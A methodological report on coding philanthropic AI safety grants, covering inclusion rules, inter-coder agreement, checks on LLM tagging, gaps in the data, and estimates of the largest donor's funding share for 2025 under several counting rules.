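| Mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The study assigned each paper to one field, so it can't measure how many belong to both, and its definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Even so, the results suggest that the fields share methods more in principle than in practice. They also weaken the argument that the fields' aims are clearly different, because only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. This matters for coders who exclude ethics because it isn't about catastrophe, since little published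 safety research is directly about catastrophe either.

Ethics grants belong on a separate line from a general-purpose AI safety total, because most readers of that total want to know how much money goes towards preventing severe, large-scale harm. The objection about definitions is still partly right, since this boundary is a choice. The coder should state that choice and give the ethics figure next to the total, so that readers can add the two figures.

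### Why ethics grants lower the largest donor's share

The 13 funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s summary table do not include Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar or Mozilla. If Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gave none of the ethics money, *c* in the earlier formula is zero and Coefficient Giving's share falls to (1 − *w*)*s*. Counting the OpenAI grant, the Georgetown centre and most community building raises its share, because it paid for them.

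The difference is large in McAleese's count for 2024:

| Added to McAleese's total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| An average year of longtermist community building and other "meta" work | 63.5% |
| One fifth of McGovern's 2024 giving | 50.5% |
| All of McGovern's 2024 giving | 34% |

The one-fifth figure is invented, and it is included because only part of McGovern's giving is about ethics. A coder who accepts every grant a funder describes as responsible AI could cut the share by more than 20 points, mostly by counting money for farming advice and emergency dispatch.

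The same choice matters less for 2026 because Coefficient Giving and other safety donors now expect to give much more. Adding $100 million, one year of Humanity AI's pledged funding, to the *Bulletin*'s estimates lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 51%. Adding only the $8 million in named pooled grants lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Grants that fit both descriptions

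In 2025 FLI made a grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings safety and ethics researchers together. The association's mission combines safety, ethics and alignment, but Roytburg and Miller note that its calls for papers still tend to put these topics in separate tracks.

If FLI gave severe risk from AI as its reason, the grant counts in full, with a flag because the association also works on ethics. If FLI gave only general support, the grant still counts in full, with the same flag, because of the association's activities. An equal split between aims would count one half or two thirds of the grant, depending on whether alignment is counted as a separate aim, so it would be better to split the grant by the share of conference sessions on each subject.

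The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and charities, is harder to classify. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 grant in 2025 and five programme areas, including "Safety Critical AI" and another on fairness, transparency and accountability. Humanity AI gave the Partnership another $500,000 in 2026. Splitting the grants equally across the five areas would count one fifth of each as safety funding, a total of $250,000. But neither funder names a severe, large-scale harm, so the safety programme is the only reason to count any of the money. The $250,000 therefore belongs in the upper bound, and the rest belongs on the ethics line.

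Several of MacArthur's aligned grants look much like AI governance. The Brookings Institution received $2 million to help decision-makers understand AI and reduce its risks, New America received $1 million for work that includes AI and geopolitics, and AI Now received $2 million for work on national security. A coder who counted the Georgetown centre might reasonably count these too. However, Open Philanthropy explained how its grant to the centre could prevent accidents and arms races, while MacArthur described its grants only briefly and didn't mention a comparable harm. Relying on these descriptions favours donors who use the vocabulary of AI safety, so the coder should look for a fuller description before excluding the grants.

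Classifying grants for programmes on young people requires a clear definition of "severe". A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm can do harm that is severe in the ordinary sense, but the model rule concerns harm to society on a very large scale. A grant to prevent such conversations therefore goes on the ethics line, however important it is. So does Humanity AI's $500,000 grant to Student Defense for guidance to colleges on using AI. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, which has now had two rounds of $50 million, go on neither line if they only help nonprofits try out AI. A grant to study whether AI systems could manipulate people into giving up control of them would count as safety, even if the participants were teenagers.

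The rule for all these cases is:

1. Apply the same purpose test to every donor, including donors who never use the word "safety".
2. If the grant aims to reduce severe, large-scale harm and present-day harm, count it in the safety total and flag it as multi-aim.
3. If it aims only to reduce present-day harm, put it on the ethics line.
4. If it mainly helps people to use AI, leave it out of both.
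5. Never enter the same dollars on both lines.

A fairness grant can pass the test for AI safety funding, for example if the funder paid for research on biased systems because it feared the social collapse described in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*.

### The word "safety" in a title

The word "safety" has too many meanings for a search of grant titles to replace these rules, although searching would be quicker. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, points out that it can refer to quality control or to protection against hackers. It also argues that a system can pass as safe while doing structural harm, as long as the harm is hidden. Humanity AI's security priority covers both driverless cars and automated credit decisions, and a grant for either could easily have "safety" in its title.

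A title search also misses grants that belong in the count. The search term doesn't appear in "Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology" or in the title of RAND's 2023 grant for fellowships and research on emerging technology.

Excluding titles that contain "fairness" doesn't work either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $8.02 million through the Fairness Track of its 2026 grant round. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* includes that money in its AI safety figure for the fund, so a coder who filtered out the word would drop about an eighth of the round.

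## Coding a list of grants and checking the result

Two careful people can apply the same inclusion rule to the same list of grants and get different totals. Part of the difference comes from gaps in the rule and part from mistakes, so a coder needs a procedure for distinguishing the two.

### Preparing the list

The coder first sets the period, the unit and the day to copy the records. Under the model rule, the unit is one approved grant, counted in full in the year it was approved. Copying the records too early leaves grants out. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 Coefficient Giving grants for 2025 in its August 2026 version and 232 by mid-October.

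Next, the coder removes duplicates. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, did this for 58,746 projects of the US National Institutes of Health by matching reference numbers. Philanthropic funders have no shared numbering, so the coder has to compare recipients, amounts and dates, and inspect close matches by hand. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory. The $885,000 grant to the same university for "AI Safety Research" had a different label. The coder can tell whether these are two grants or two records of one only by comparing the amounts and dates.

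Copied data also contains import errors. When the *EA Grants Database* opened, one user noticed that its smallest grants looked like parsing errors, and another found that recent Coefficient Giving grants were missing. Its creator fixed both problems. Sorting the list by amount and then by date takes a few minutes and would catch either problem. If an amount is missing, the coder should enter it as unknown, because a blank can turn into a zero, which leaves the grant's amount out of the total.

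### The codebook and the pilot sample

A codebook is the inclusion rule written out with definitions, examples and instructions for awkward cases. Real entries make the best examples:

| Database entry | Code | Note in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin, "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory" | In, technical research | The title states the purpose |
| SecureBio, "AI Benchmark Improvements" | In, evaluations | The title names no harm, but the recipient works on biological threats and the funder listed the grant under AI risk |
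| SeedAI, "General Support" | Unclear | AI policy work can have many aims, so look for a fuller description |

Clear instructions can greatly increase agreement between coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-classification tasks from political science, with themselves as the human coders. For one task, they rewrote a vague codebook with sharper definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among them rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Familiarity may explain some of the gain, because they coded the same texts both times. But most of the recent language models they tested, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with them more under the new codebook.

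Two people then independently code a pilot sample of about 100 randomly chosen grants to see how often the codebook fails. They should also code the largest grants on the list.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the two coders, A and B, code 100 grants like this:

| | B includes | B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| **A includes** | 60 | 10 |
| **A excludes** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 grants, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each coder includes 70% of the grants, and two people who did so at random would both include 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both exclude 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the remaining distance that the coders cover:

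κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

With only 100 grants this is a loose estimate, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa can be misleading without the raw agreement figure beside it. If the coders had both included 78 grants and both excluded two, with the same 20 disputes, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would drop to 0.05 because chance alone would produce 79% agreement. This is likely to happen with a list already filtered for AI, where nearly every grant counts. Nakamura and colleagues had the reverse case, where few texts belonged to the category. In four of their tasks, raw agreement was above 85%, but their chance-corrected measure, which is related to kappa, was below 0.45.

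The number of categories also affects how often coders agree. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people classifying the same software-engineering papers agreed on 65.9% of them with 22 categories and 86.4% with three. The kappas were closer, at 0.62 and 0.68, because agreeing by chance is much less likely with 22 categories. A coder should therefore calculate one kappa for whether a grant counts and another for its activity, and not average them.

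### Weighting agreement by dollars

Kappa gives a $20,000 grant the same weight as a $50 million grant. If 99 of the 100 grants above are worth $1 million each and the last is worth $50 million, kappa is the same whether both coders include the large grant or it is one of the ten that only A includes.

| | Counting grants | Counting dollars, large grant agreed | Counting dollars, large grant disputed |
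|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 87% | 54% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Counted by A | 70 grants | $119 million | $119 million |
| Counted by B | 70 grants | $119 million | $70 million |

The dollar columns use the same formula, with each grant's share of the money in place of its share of the list. When the large grant is in dispute, it outweighs the other 19 disputed grants combined. It would take more than 1,900 disputed grants of Manifund's average size, about $26,000, to match it.

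A single grant can change a dollar-weighted kappa substantially, so it is a poor measure of how good the coders are and works better as a warning sign. The two totals are more useful to readers, since "between $70 million and $119 million" shows how much the disagreement affects the result. Readers also need the gross amount in dispute, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. In the middle column, A and B reach the same total while disagreeing about $20 million of grants.

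### Settling differences and coding the rest

The coders should settle disputes starting with the largest grant. If one of them made a slip, they correct it. If the codebook didn't cover the case, they add a rule and recode any earlier grants it affects. If one coder knew something about the project that the other didn't, they look for the funder's or the grantee's announcement. If both understand the grant the same way and still disagree, they should leave it in dispute and report the total with and without it, because a forced consensus would hide a real difference of opinion.

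Coders also need to keep the codes they assigned before discussing their disagreements. Agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that coders would agree when working independently, so the revised codebook needs a test on a fresh sample.

One person or a language model can then code the rest. Next, somebody checks grants by hand, starting with the largest regardless of funder, until the checked grants cover most of the money. The coder then publishes a file with a row for every grant, including those left out. Each row should include the funder, recipient, amount, approval date, funder's label, code, flags and a brief explanation. The file should also include the codebook version and the date the coder copied the records.

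### Manifund's Trace database

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a public database that already lists many of the relevant grants. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders. By 1 November the database listed $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The total grew by a quarter in under three months, so a figure from Trace is hard to interpret without its date.

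Trace draws on funders' databases, tax filings, grantees' announcements and older collections, and anyone can download the data. Manifund describes the cause tags as "mostly done by AI" and possibly inaccurate. For funders that don't report their donations, Trace includes rough estimates, marked as such. One of these funders is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Trace lists $47 million for it, but individual grants make up only 9% of that. Nobody can code the other 91%, so it belongs on a separate line.

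The database also includes entries that a count of philanthropic AI safety grants doesn't need, such as animal welfare grants, which came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, and records from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some of its sources overlap. It uses records from both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, and it uses both the Future of Life Institute's grants data and its tax filings. A coder who starts from Trace should still run the duplicate check.

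Machine tags like these are good for finding candidate grants, especially from unfamiliar funders, and for sorting thousands of small grants, where tagging errors barely change the total. They are a poor basis for calculating a donor's share until someone has tested them and coded the large grants by hand. A coder also can't use a tag to settle a disputed category without knowing what definition the model was given.

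### How well language models code text

Some cheap models code clear texts almost perfectly. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels about 97–99% of the time, and several top models could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But Haman assigned a label only when three stronger models agreed on it, so the test is weak evidence of how models handle borderline cases.

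Grant lists are full of borderline cases, and Nakamura and colleagues are a better guide to these. In the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the seven harder tasks, the humans agreed with each other at only 0.28, and the same 12 models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models therefore did about as well as the people, but the people had no training for the tasks, and a practised team would probably have done better.

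Models have also coded real grants. Nananukul and Kejriwal used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify every health project on their list from its title, abstract and project terms. They told it to count a project as AI research only if AI methods played a substantive part, and it counted 9,363, or 15.9%. A model has much less information when a grant comes with only a title like "General Support".

The human sample is useful even when several models vote, because a unanimous vote may only mean that the models made the same mistake. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders. Disagreement between models is more informative. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, it was about three times as high on texts that human coders also disagreed about, so it is an easy way to choose which grants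 a person should read.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied how labelling errors affect conclusions by repeating 37 annotation tasks with 18 models and using the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. That rate may not apply to grant coding, because newer models may do better and a sum of grants is not a hypothesis test. Choosing among a few models and prompt wordings was also enough to produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Somebody who wanted a donor's share to look small could likewise try different prompts until one gave a low figure. The coder should therefore choose the model version and the prompt before seeing any totals, and publish both.

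### Testing machine tags on a hand-coded sample

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) shows how to run the test. Its authors drew random samples from the abstracts a model had labelled as biology and from those it had labelled as something else, then coded both samples without seeing the labels. The model was right about 95% of the sampled abstracts it had labelled as biology and 89% of the others.

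The authors cared more about the first figure, because a missed abstract only made their sample smaller. For a funding total both matter. Let *I* be the dollars tagged as AI safety and *O* the dollars tagged as anything else. If a fraction *p* of the first sum and a fraction *v* of the second have the right tag, then

estimated total = *pI* + (1 − *v*)*O*.

Suppose *I* is $900 million, *O* is $600 million, and the rates are the same as for the biology abstracts. The estimate is 0.95 × 900 + 0.11 × 600 = $921 million, so the errors nearly cancel. If *O* were $3 billion, as it could be in a database with many global health grants, the estimate would be $1,185 million. When *O* is very large, even a low rate of missed grants can cause a larger error than all the false inclusions.

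This works only if both rates are shares of grant dollars. The simplest way to get them is to code every large grant by hand and randomly sample only the small ones.

Reviewers should check a larger sample of grants from catch-all categories, where errors can be more common. When the biology model sorted abstracts into subfields, it was right for 93–100% of those it placed in the three named subfields but only 72% of those in "other". In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study of health research, the model first put 41.5% of AI projects under "Other" for disease area, and human review cut that to 17.7%. In a grants database, the equivalent might be a tag such as "community" or "global catastrophic risks".

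### When the records change after the count

A coder can do all this correctly and still be unable to reproduce the result a month later, because the funder's list may have changed. Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund listed $97.0 million of grants for 2025 in mid-September 2026 and $85.0 million by 1 October, the $12 million drop mentioned earlier. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* took both readings but could only infer the cause.

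The drop's effect on a count depends on its cause. If the funder changed the approval dates of some grants, $12 million moved from 2025 to another year. If it moved the grants to its AI fund, a count of the AI fund alone would rise by $12 million and a count of both funds wouldn't change. The funder might also have corrected some amounts or removed entries. A coder can't tell which happened from the two totals, but could find out by matching the rows in two dated copies of the full list and seeing what had changed. The drop is 12% of the fund's earlier figure for 2025 but only about 3% of the two funds' combined giving that year, so it matters most to someone who studies field-building separately.

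Reorganisations change labels on a larger scale. Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster — LLM Misuse Database* lists a $223,000 grant under the fund name "Navigating Transformative AI", but the description still uses the older focus area, potential risks from advanced AI. A coder who searches old and new copies of the records for only one label will miss grants in one of them.

Other funders revise their figures too. On 30 September, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $64.58 million in recommendations for its main 2026 round. Two weeks later the figure was $63.13 million, and the fund had publicly withdrawn one recommendation in the meantime.

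### Thin descriptions and missing grants

Careful coding can't supply information that the funder left out. From 2012 to mid-2025, Coefficient Giving wrote a page with a brief summary for most of its grants. It no longer does, so the database entry is the main record for newer grants. The title of the misuse-database grant alone doesn't show whether the project concerns catastrophic misuse or ordinary fraud, but the summary at least links it to the funder's work on AI risk.

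Climate researchers had the same trouble when they rechecked aid projects. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022) reports that one team recoded 4,757 projects from their descriptions and used a separate code for those with too little information. The team argued that these could count as zero, since the official rules require the documents to state a climate aim. Counting unclear AI safety grants as zero would penalize funders for writing short descriptions. Listing those grants separately avoids this. Experts with access to fuller project documents recoded another set of only 117 aid projects, and grant coders will probably find this kind of research practical only for the largest unclear grants.

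Missing grants are a more serious limit because they can't be coded at all. In a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving named three large AI safety grants: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found none of them in the public database. They total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that the funder's AI fund listed there for 2026. A coder who relied on the database would have missed about half the money known from the two sources combined.

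Smaller funders have gaps as well:

- The Long-Term Future Fund's public database holds 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million.
- BlueDot reports 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million, but its browsable list has 851 entries worth $2.1 million.

Some grants are deliberately left out of published lists. *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish their grants. These grants were worth $1.41 million, about 12% of what the fund paid out over 16 months.

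Scaling up the published grants to match the funder's own total is reasonable for the total but not for the categories within it, because the missing grants may differ from the published ones. Manifund publishes every grant and advises that grants unsuited to publication go through other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving withholds some grants for safety or privacy reasons, especially where grantees work in sensitive political settings. Policy work may therefore be more common among the missing grants than the published ones. A coder should add any missing grant that the funder or grantee has announced, code it from the announcement, and list the remaining gap as money of unknown purpose.

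## The grants of 2025 counted under five rules

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding in 2025 was about 56%, 67%, 72% or 75%, depending on which grants a coder includes. For technical research alone, the public figures show only that the share was at least about 50%. All these results compare Coefficient Giving with eight other donors, most of whose figures are rough.

### Each donor's figure

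Coefficient Giving's public grant lists showed $324.3 million for its AI fund and $85.0 million for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund when *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* recorded them in mid-October 2026. The chief executive's annual letter gives $157 million for technical safety research, and the organization's September post gives $65 million for biosecurity.

| Other donor | 2025 ($ million) | Main problem |
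|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 60.0 | Probably covers other causes too |
| Macroscopic | 30.0 | Not divided by cause |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29.4 | Includes conditional matching pledges |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15.0 | Mostly an outside estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | Rounded down from "more than $10 million" |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 7.1 | Far below the grants in its accounts |
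| Manifund | 6.0 | Includes some of AISTOF's money |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | May include grants outside AI |
| Total | 158.7 | |

Longview's figure matters most because it is the largest. The *Bulletin* takes the $60 million from a post in which a staff member gave it as the money Longview had directed that year, without separating AI from other causes such as nuclear weapons policy. A later job advert put the total for all causes at more than $75 million. Both figures seem to be Longview's total for all causes at different dates, so dividing $60 million by $75 million doesn't show that AI received 80% of the money. Longview hasn't published an AI total. If AI received half of the $60 million, in line with its share of Longview's staff, the right entry would be $30 million.

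Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a programme that also covers animal welfare and the risks from fanatical ideologies, so the AI grants must be less than the total unless all the 2025 grants concerned AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $29.4 million is the midpoint of the tally by cause, and it includes most or all of the fund's $9.7 million in conditional matching pledges.

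AISTOF publishes no annual total, so the $15 million is Manifund's estimate. The fund reports raising more than $30 million since 2023, which suggests that $10 million is also a reasonable guess for one year. Manifund's figure for its own grants presumably includes the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund's platform in 2025, but this overlap is easy to subtract.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $2.0 million for its "2025" grantmaking cycle, which ran into the second quarter of 2026. The largest grant it lists for the cycle, $200,000 to the research group Forethought, dates from February 2026. A coder counting by calendar year needs the platform's total of $5.9 million instead.

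FLI lists eight grants worth $7.08 million in total, including $1 million to the media company HITRECORD. Its accounts show $26.7 million in grants for the same year. The $19.6 million difference could be grants that FLI hasn't listed or transfers to related organisations, which the model rule leaves out.

The table omits some donors. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money for AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If that period includes 2025 and the spending was even, about $20 million of it was spent that year. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund could add another $5 million, some of it from companies.

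The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, shouldn't have its own row. It has raised £27 million from governments, companies and foundations, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF are among its backers, so adding the whole fund would count their contributions twice and include government and company money.

### The five shares

| What the coder counts | Coefficient Giving ($ million) | Other donors ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Coefficient Giving's share |
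|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its AI fund | 324.3 | 158.7 | 483.0 | 67.1% |
| Its AI and catastrophic-risk funds | 409.3 | 158.7 | 568.0 | 72.1% |
| Both funds and biosecurity | 474.3 | 161.3 | 635.6 | 74.6% |
| Technical research only | 157.0 | 158.7 at most | 315.7 at most | 49.7% at least |
| Its AI fund, plus ethics grants | 324.3 | 258.7 | 583.0 | 55.6% |

Adding the catastrophic-risk fund raises the share by 4.9 points because all $85.0 million comes from Coefficient Giving. It also corrects an inconsistency between donors. The other donors' totals already include grants for training and community work, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to MATS, but counting only Coefficient Giving's AI fund leaves out most of its grants for such work.

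The catastrophic-risk label could also cover work unrelated to AI, but little of the money in one available sample went to such work. Good Ventures lists ten grants under that label from March to June 2025, worth $37.1 million. Judging by their titles and recipients, seven of them, worth $35.8 million, are for AI safety, including $25.6 million for BlueDot and $6.65 million for field-building at FAR.AI. Even if a coder added only those seven grants to the AI fund, the share would be 69.4%.

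Counting biosecurity grants adds $65 million from Coefficient Giving and $2.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of the added money, so its share of the total, previously 72%, rises again. The comparison omits health foundations and other large biosecurity funders, so 96% is not Coefficient Giving's share of all biosecurity funding.

Most of this biosecurity money wouldn't count under the model rule without further evidence. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call mentions viruses engineered with AI tools, but also mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A grant for work on mirror bacteria could be worth making even if AI had no role in biology.

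The technical figure looks low because it compares Coefficient Giving's technical grants with everything the other donors gave. Removing the other donors' governance and training grants can only raise Coefficient Giving's share. Sorting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recipients by main activity suggests that roughly $5–8 million, or 18–28% of the fund's AI midpoint, went to technical research. The amount depends mostly on how the coder treats the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, which also try to influence policy. If all of Schmidt Sciences' money and a quarter of the other donors' went to technical research, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 77%. This estimate extrapolates from one fund's list, but it shows that the narrowest rule could easily produce the highest share.

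Ethics grants lower Coefficient Giving's share because they come from other donors. The $100 million in the table is one year of Humanity AI's pledge, but the coalition launched in October 2025 and can't have made that much in grants that year. Adding only its $18 million in named grants, some of them from 2026, gives a share of 64.7%. Nobody seems to have published a total for ethics grants made in 2025. That total would have to reach about $166 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half.

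### What comes from coding and what from poor data

The five rules would give different results even with perfect records, because people disagree about whether training, biosecurity and ethics grants count as AI safety funding. Gaps in the records add further uncertainty. The next table starts from the 67.1% for the AI fund and changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the other donors' figures | Coefficient Giving's share |
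|---|---|
| Longview gave $30 million to AI | 71.6% |
| Longview gave $75 million to AI | 65.1% |
| Half of Macroscopic's grants were for AI | 69.3% |
| No donor met the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching conditions | 68.5% |
| FLI's full $26.7 million counts | 64.5% |
| Astralis gave $20 million | 64.5% |
| The AISTOF overlap comes out of Manifund's figure | 67.4% |

Applying every change that reduces the other donors' total, and counting Longview at $30 million, cuts that total to $102.2 million and raises the share to 76%. Applying every change that increases the total, counting Longview at $75 million and including the AI Safety Fund's $5 million, brings it to $218.3 million and lowers the share to 60%. This 16-point range is nearly as wide as the 19 points between the ethics and biosecurity counts, and it comes almost entirely from missing information. A breakdown of Longview's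 giving would narrow it the most.

Coefficient Giving's own records have gaps too. In September 2026, it reported having committed $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and field-building. The *Bulletin* concludes that the public list for the AI fund understates the funder's AI giving, since that list totals only $324.3 million. That may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because much of the field-building is in the catastrophic-risk fund, and the two funds' lists together total $409.3 million.

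Let *G* be the governance grants that the $351 million leaves out, *E* the other listed grants that it leaves out, and *M* the commitments it includes that are missing from both lists. Then

351 = 409.3 − *G* − *E* + *M*, so *M* = *G* + *E* − 58.3.

If governance and other excluded grants came to $58.3 million, the lists could be complete. If they came to $100 million, $41.7 million would be missing. The calculation assumes both sources date grants the same way.

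The number of grants is better evidence of a gap. Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 technical safety grants for 2025, but the AI fund's list has 189 entries of all kinds for that year. An earlier version of the *Bulletin* found 184, so late publication explains a few of the missing entries. The lists also combine some similar grants, and a few technical grants may appear under another fund, so the difference doesn't show how much money is missing. Replacing $324.3 million with $351 million would raise the share only from 67.1% to 68.9%.

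A coder can decide whether to enter commitments or payments. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* describes the three-year, $28.7 million award that makes up nearly 9% of the AI fund's 2025 total. That award and the field-building grant in April brought Coefficient Giving's commitments to FAR.AI that year to $35.3 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees. Counting only a third of the three-year awards to FAR.AI and BlueDot lowers the two funds' share from 72.1% to 70.2%. A fair comparison would also spread other donors' long grants over their terms, but most of those donors don't publish the information needed.

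### Did more than half come from Good Ventures?

On 21 December 2024, Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy. McAleese's count for that year supports this claim, with 57% of funding coming from Open Philanthropy. The total includes some government and company grants that Todd excluded, so removing them would raise Open Philanthropy's share.

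Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. Its comparison with climate philanthropy implies that all donors gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for that year would be only 22–37% of that total. If the $168 million leaves out governance, the true share is higher, but governance grants would have to add at least $57 million to bring it to half, even if the total was $450 million. The same post calls Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It doesn't explain which grants the implied total includes, so outsiders can't reconcile it with McAleese's $111.2 million.

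For 2025, the main difficulty is that Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money. It directed over $1 billion across all causes, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter doesn't say how much of this went to AI. A coder can test Todd's claim in two ways:

- **The public lists contain only Good Ventures' money.** This is close to how Berger described the database. The other donors' gifts then have to be added to the total. If all $200 million went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share would be 53% counting the AI and catastrophic-risk funds, and 47% counting only the AI fund.
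- **A fifth of the listed money came from other donors.** This matches their share of the funder's giving across all causes. Good Ventures' share would then be 58% for the two funds and 54% for the AI fund alone.

The first case is deliberately harsh, because some of the $200 million certainly went elsewhere. Some of it may also be in the table already, because Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and refers some of them to Longview and AISTOF. The totals for Longview and AISTOF would include any money those donors gave through them.

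Todd's claim therefore very probably holds for 2025 when the count includes field-building and excludes ethics. If the count includes $100 million of ethics grants and credits a fifth of the AI fund's money to other donors, Good Ventures' share falls to 44%. Todd was writing for people who wanted to fund safety work, so the count without ethics suits his argument better. He also wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it. That claim is about individual budgets, so a total for the field can't confirm or refute it.

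### Reporting every defensible result

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they noticed that a study's result could depend on many small decisions about how to prepare the data. One response was multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat the calculation under every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results. Researchers can calculate and publish grant totals in the same way.

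The next table gives eight counts, one for each combination of three coding choices: whether to add the catastrophic-risk fund, biosecurity and $100 million of ethics grants to the AI fund. The columns use the low, central and high totals for the other donors from the data checks above.

| Added to the AI fund | Others low | Others central | Others high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0% | 67.1% | 59.8% |
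| Catastrophic-risk fund | 80.0% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| Biosecurity | 78.8% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Catastrophic-risk fund and biosecurity | 81.9% | 74.6% | 68.2% |
| Ethics | 61.6% | 55.6% | 50.5% |
| Catastrophic-risk fund and ethics | 66.9% | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Biosecurity and ethics | 65.5% | 59.8% | 54.8% |
| All three | 69.8% | 64.5% | 59.6% |

Coefficient Giving directed more than half of the money in all 24 results. This is stronger support than any single percentage, because a reader who rejects one of the choices can look at another row. The technical count isn't in the table because the other donors' technical spending is too uncertain.

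The 24 results are not equally likely, though, and their average is not meaningful. The low and high columns apply only if all the uncertain figures err in the same direction, which is improbable. Some rows are also hard to justify, such as those that add biosecurity but leave out AI safety training.

The method can also mislead if the coder chooses the options badly. Adding ten slightly different treatments of ethics grants would fill the table with low shares and make a high one look unusual. The coder should write down the choices, with a reason for each option, before calculating any shares. The coder can leave out small choices. For example, removing the AISTOF overlap moves the share by a quarter of a point, and including it as a fourth choice would double the number of results without adding useful information.

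### A template for a short report

Most readers won't want 24 percentages. A coder can put the full table in an appendix and report three counts in the main text:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Technical safety research | Research, governance and field-building | The middle count plus biosecurity and ethics |
| Total | $172–316 million | $568 million | $736 million |
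| Coefficient Giving's share | 50–91% | 72% | 64% |
| Share with low or high figures for other donors | Not calculated | 65–80% | 60–70% |
| Item that moves the share most | FAR.AI, $28.7 million | FAR.AI, $28.7 million | Ethics pledges, $100 million |
| Share without that item | Minimum falls to 45% | 71% | 75% |

The upper end of the narrow range, 91%, assumes that the other donors' technical grants were only Schmidt Sciences' $10 million and about $5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other donors certainly gave more, so 91% is an upper bound. The calculation of the effect of removing FAR.AI assumes that Coefficient Giving's technical total includes the whole award.

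The middle count is closest to the model rule but only approximates it, because nobody has coded the individual grants behind most of these totals. The last two rows list only items whose size is public. Longview may have made a grant that moves the share more than FAR.AI's does, but it doesn't publish enough detail to tell.

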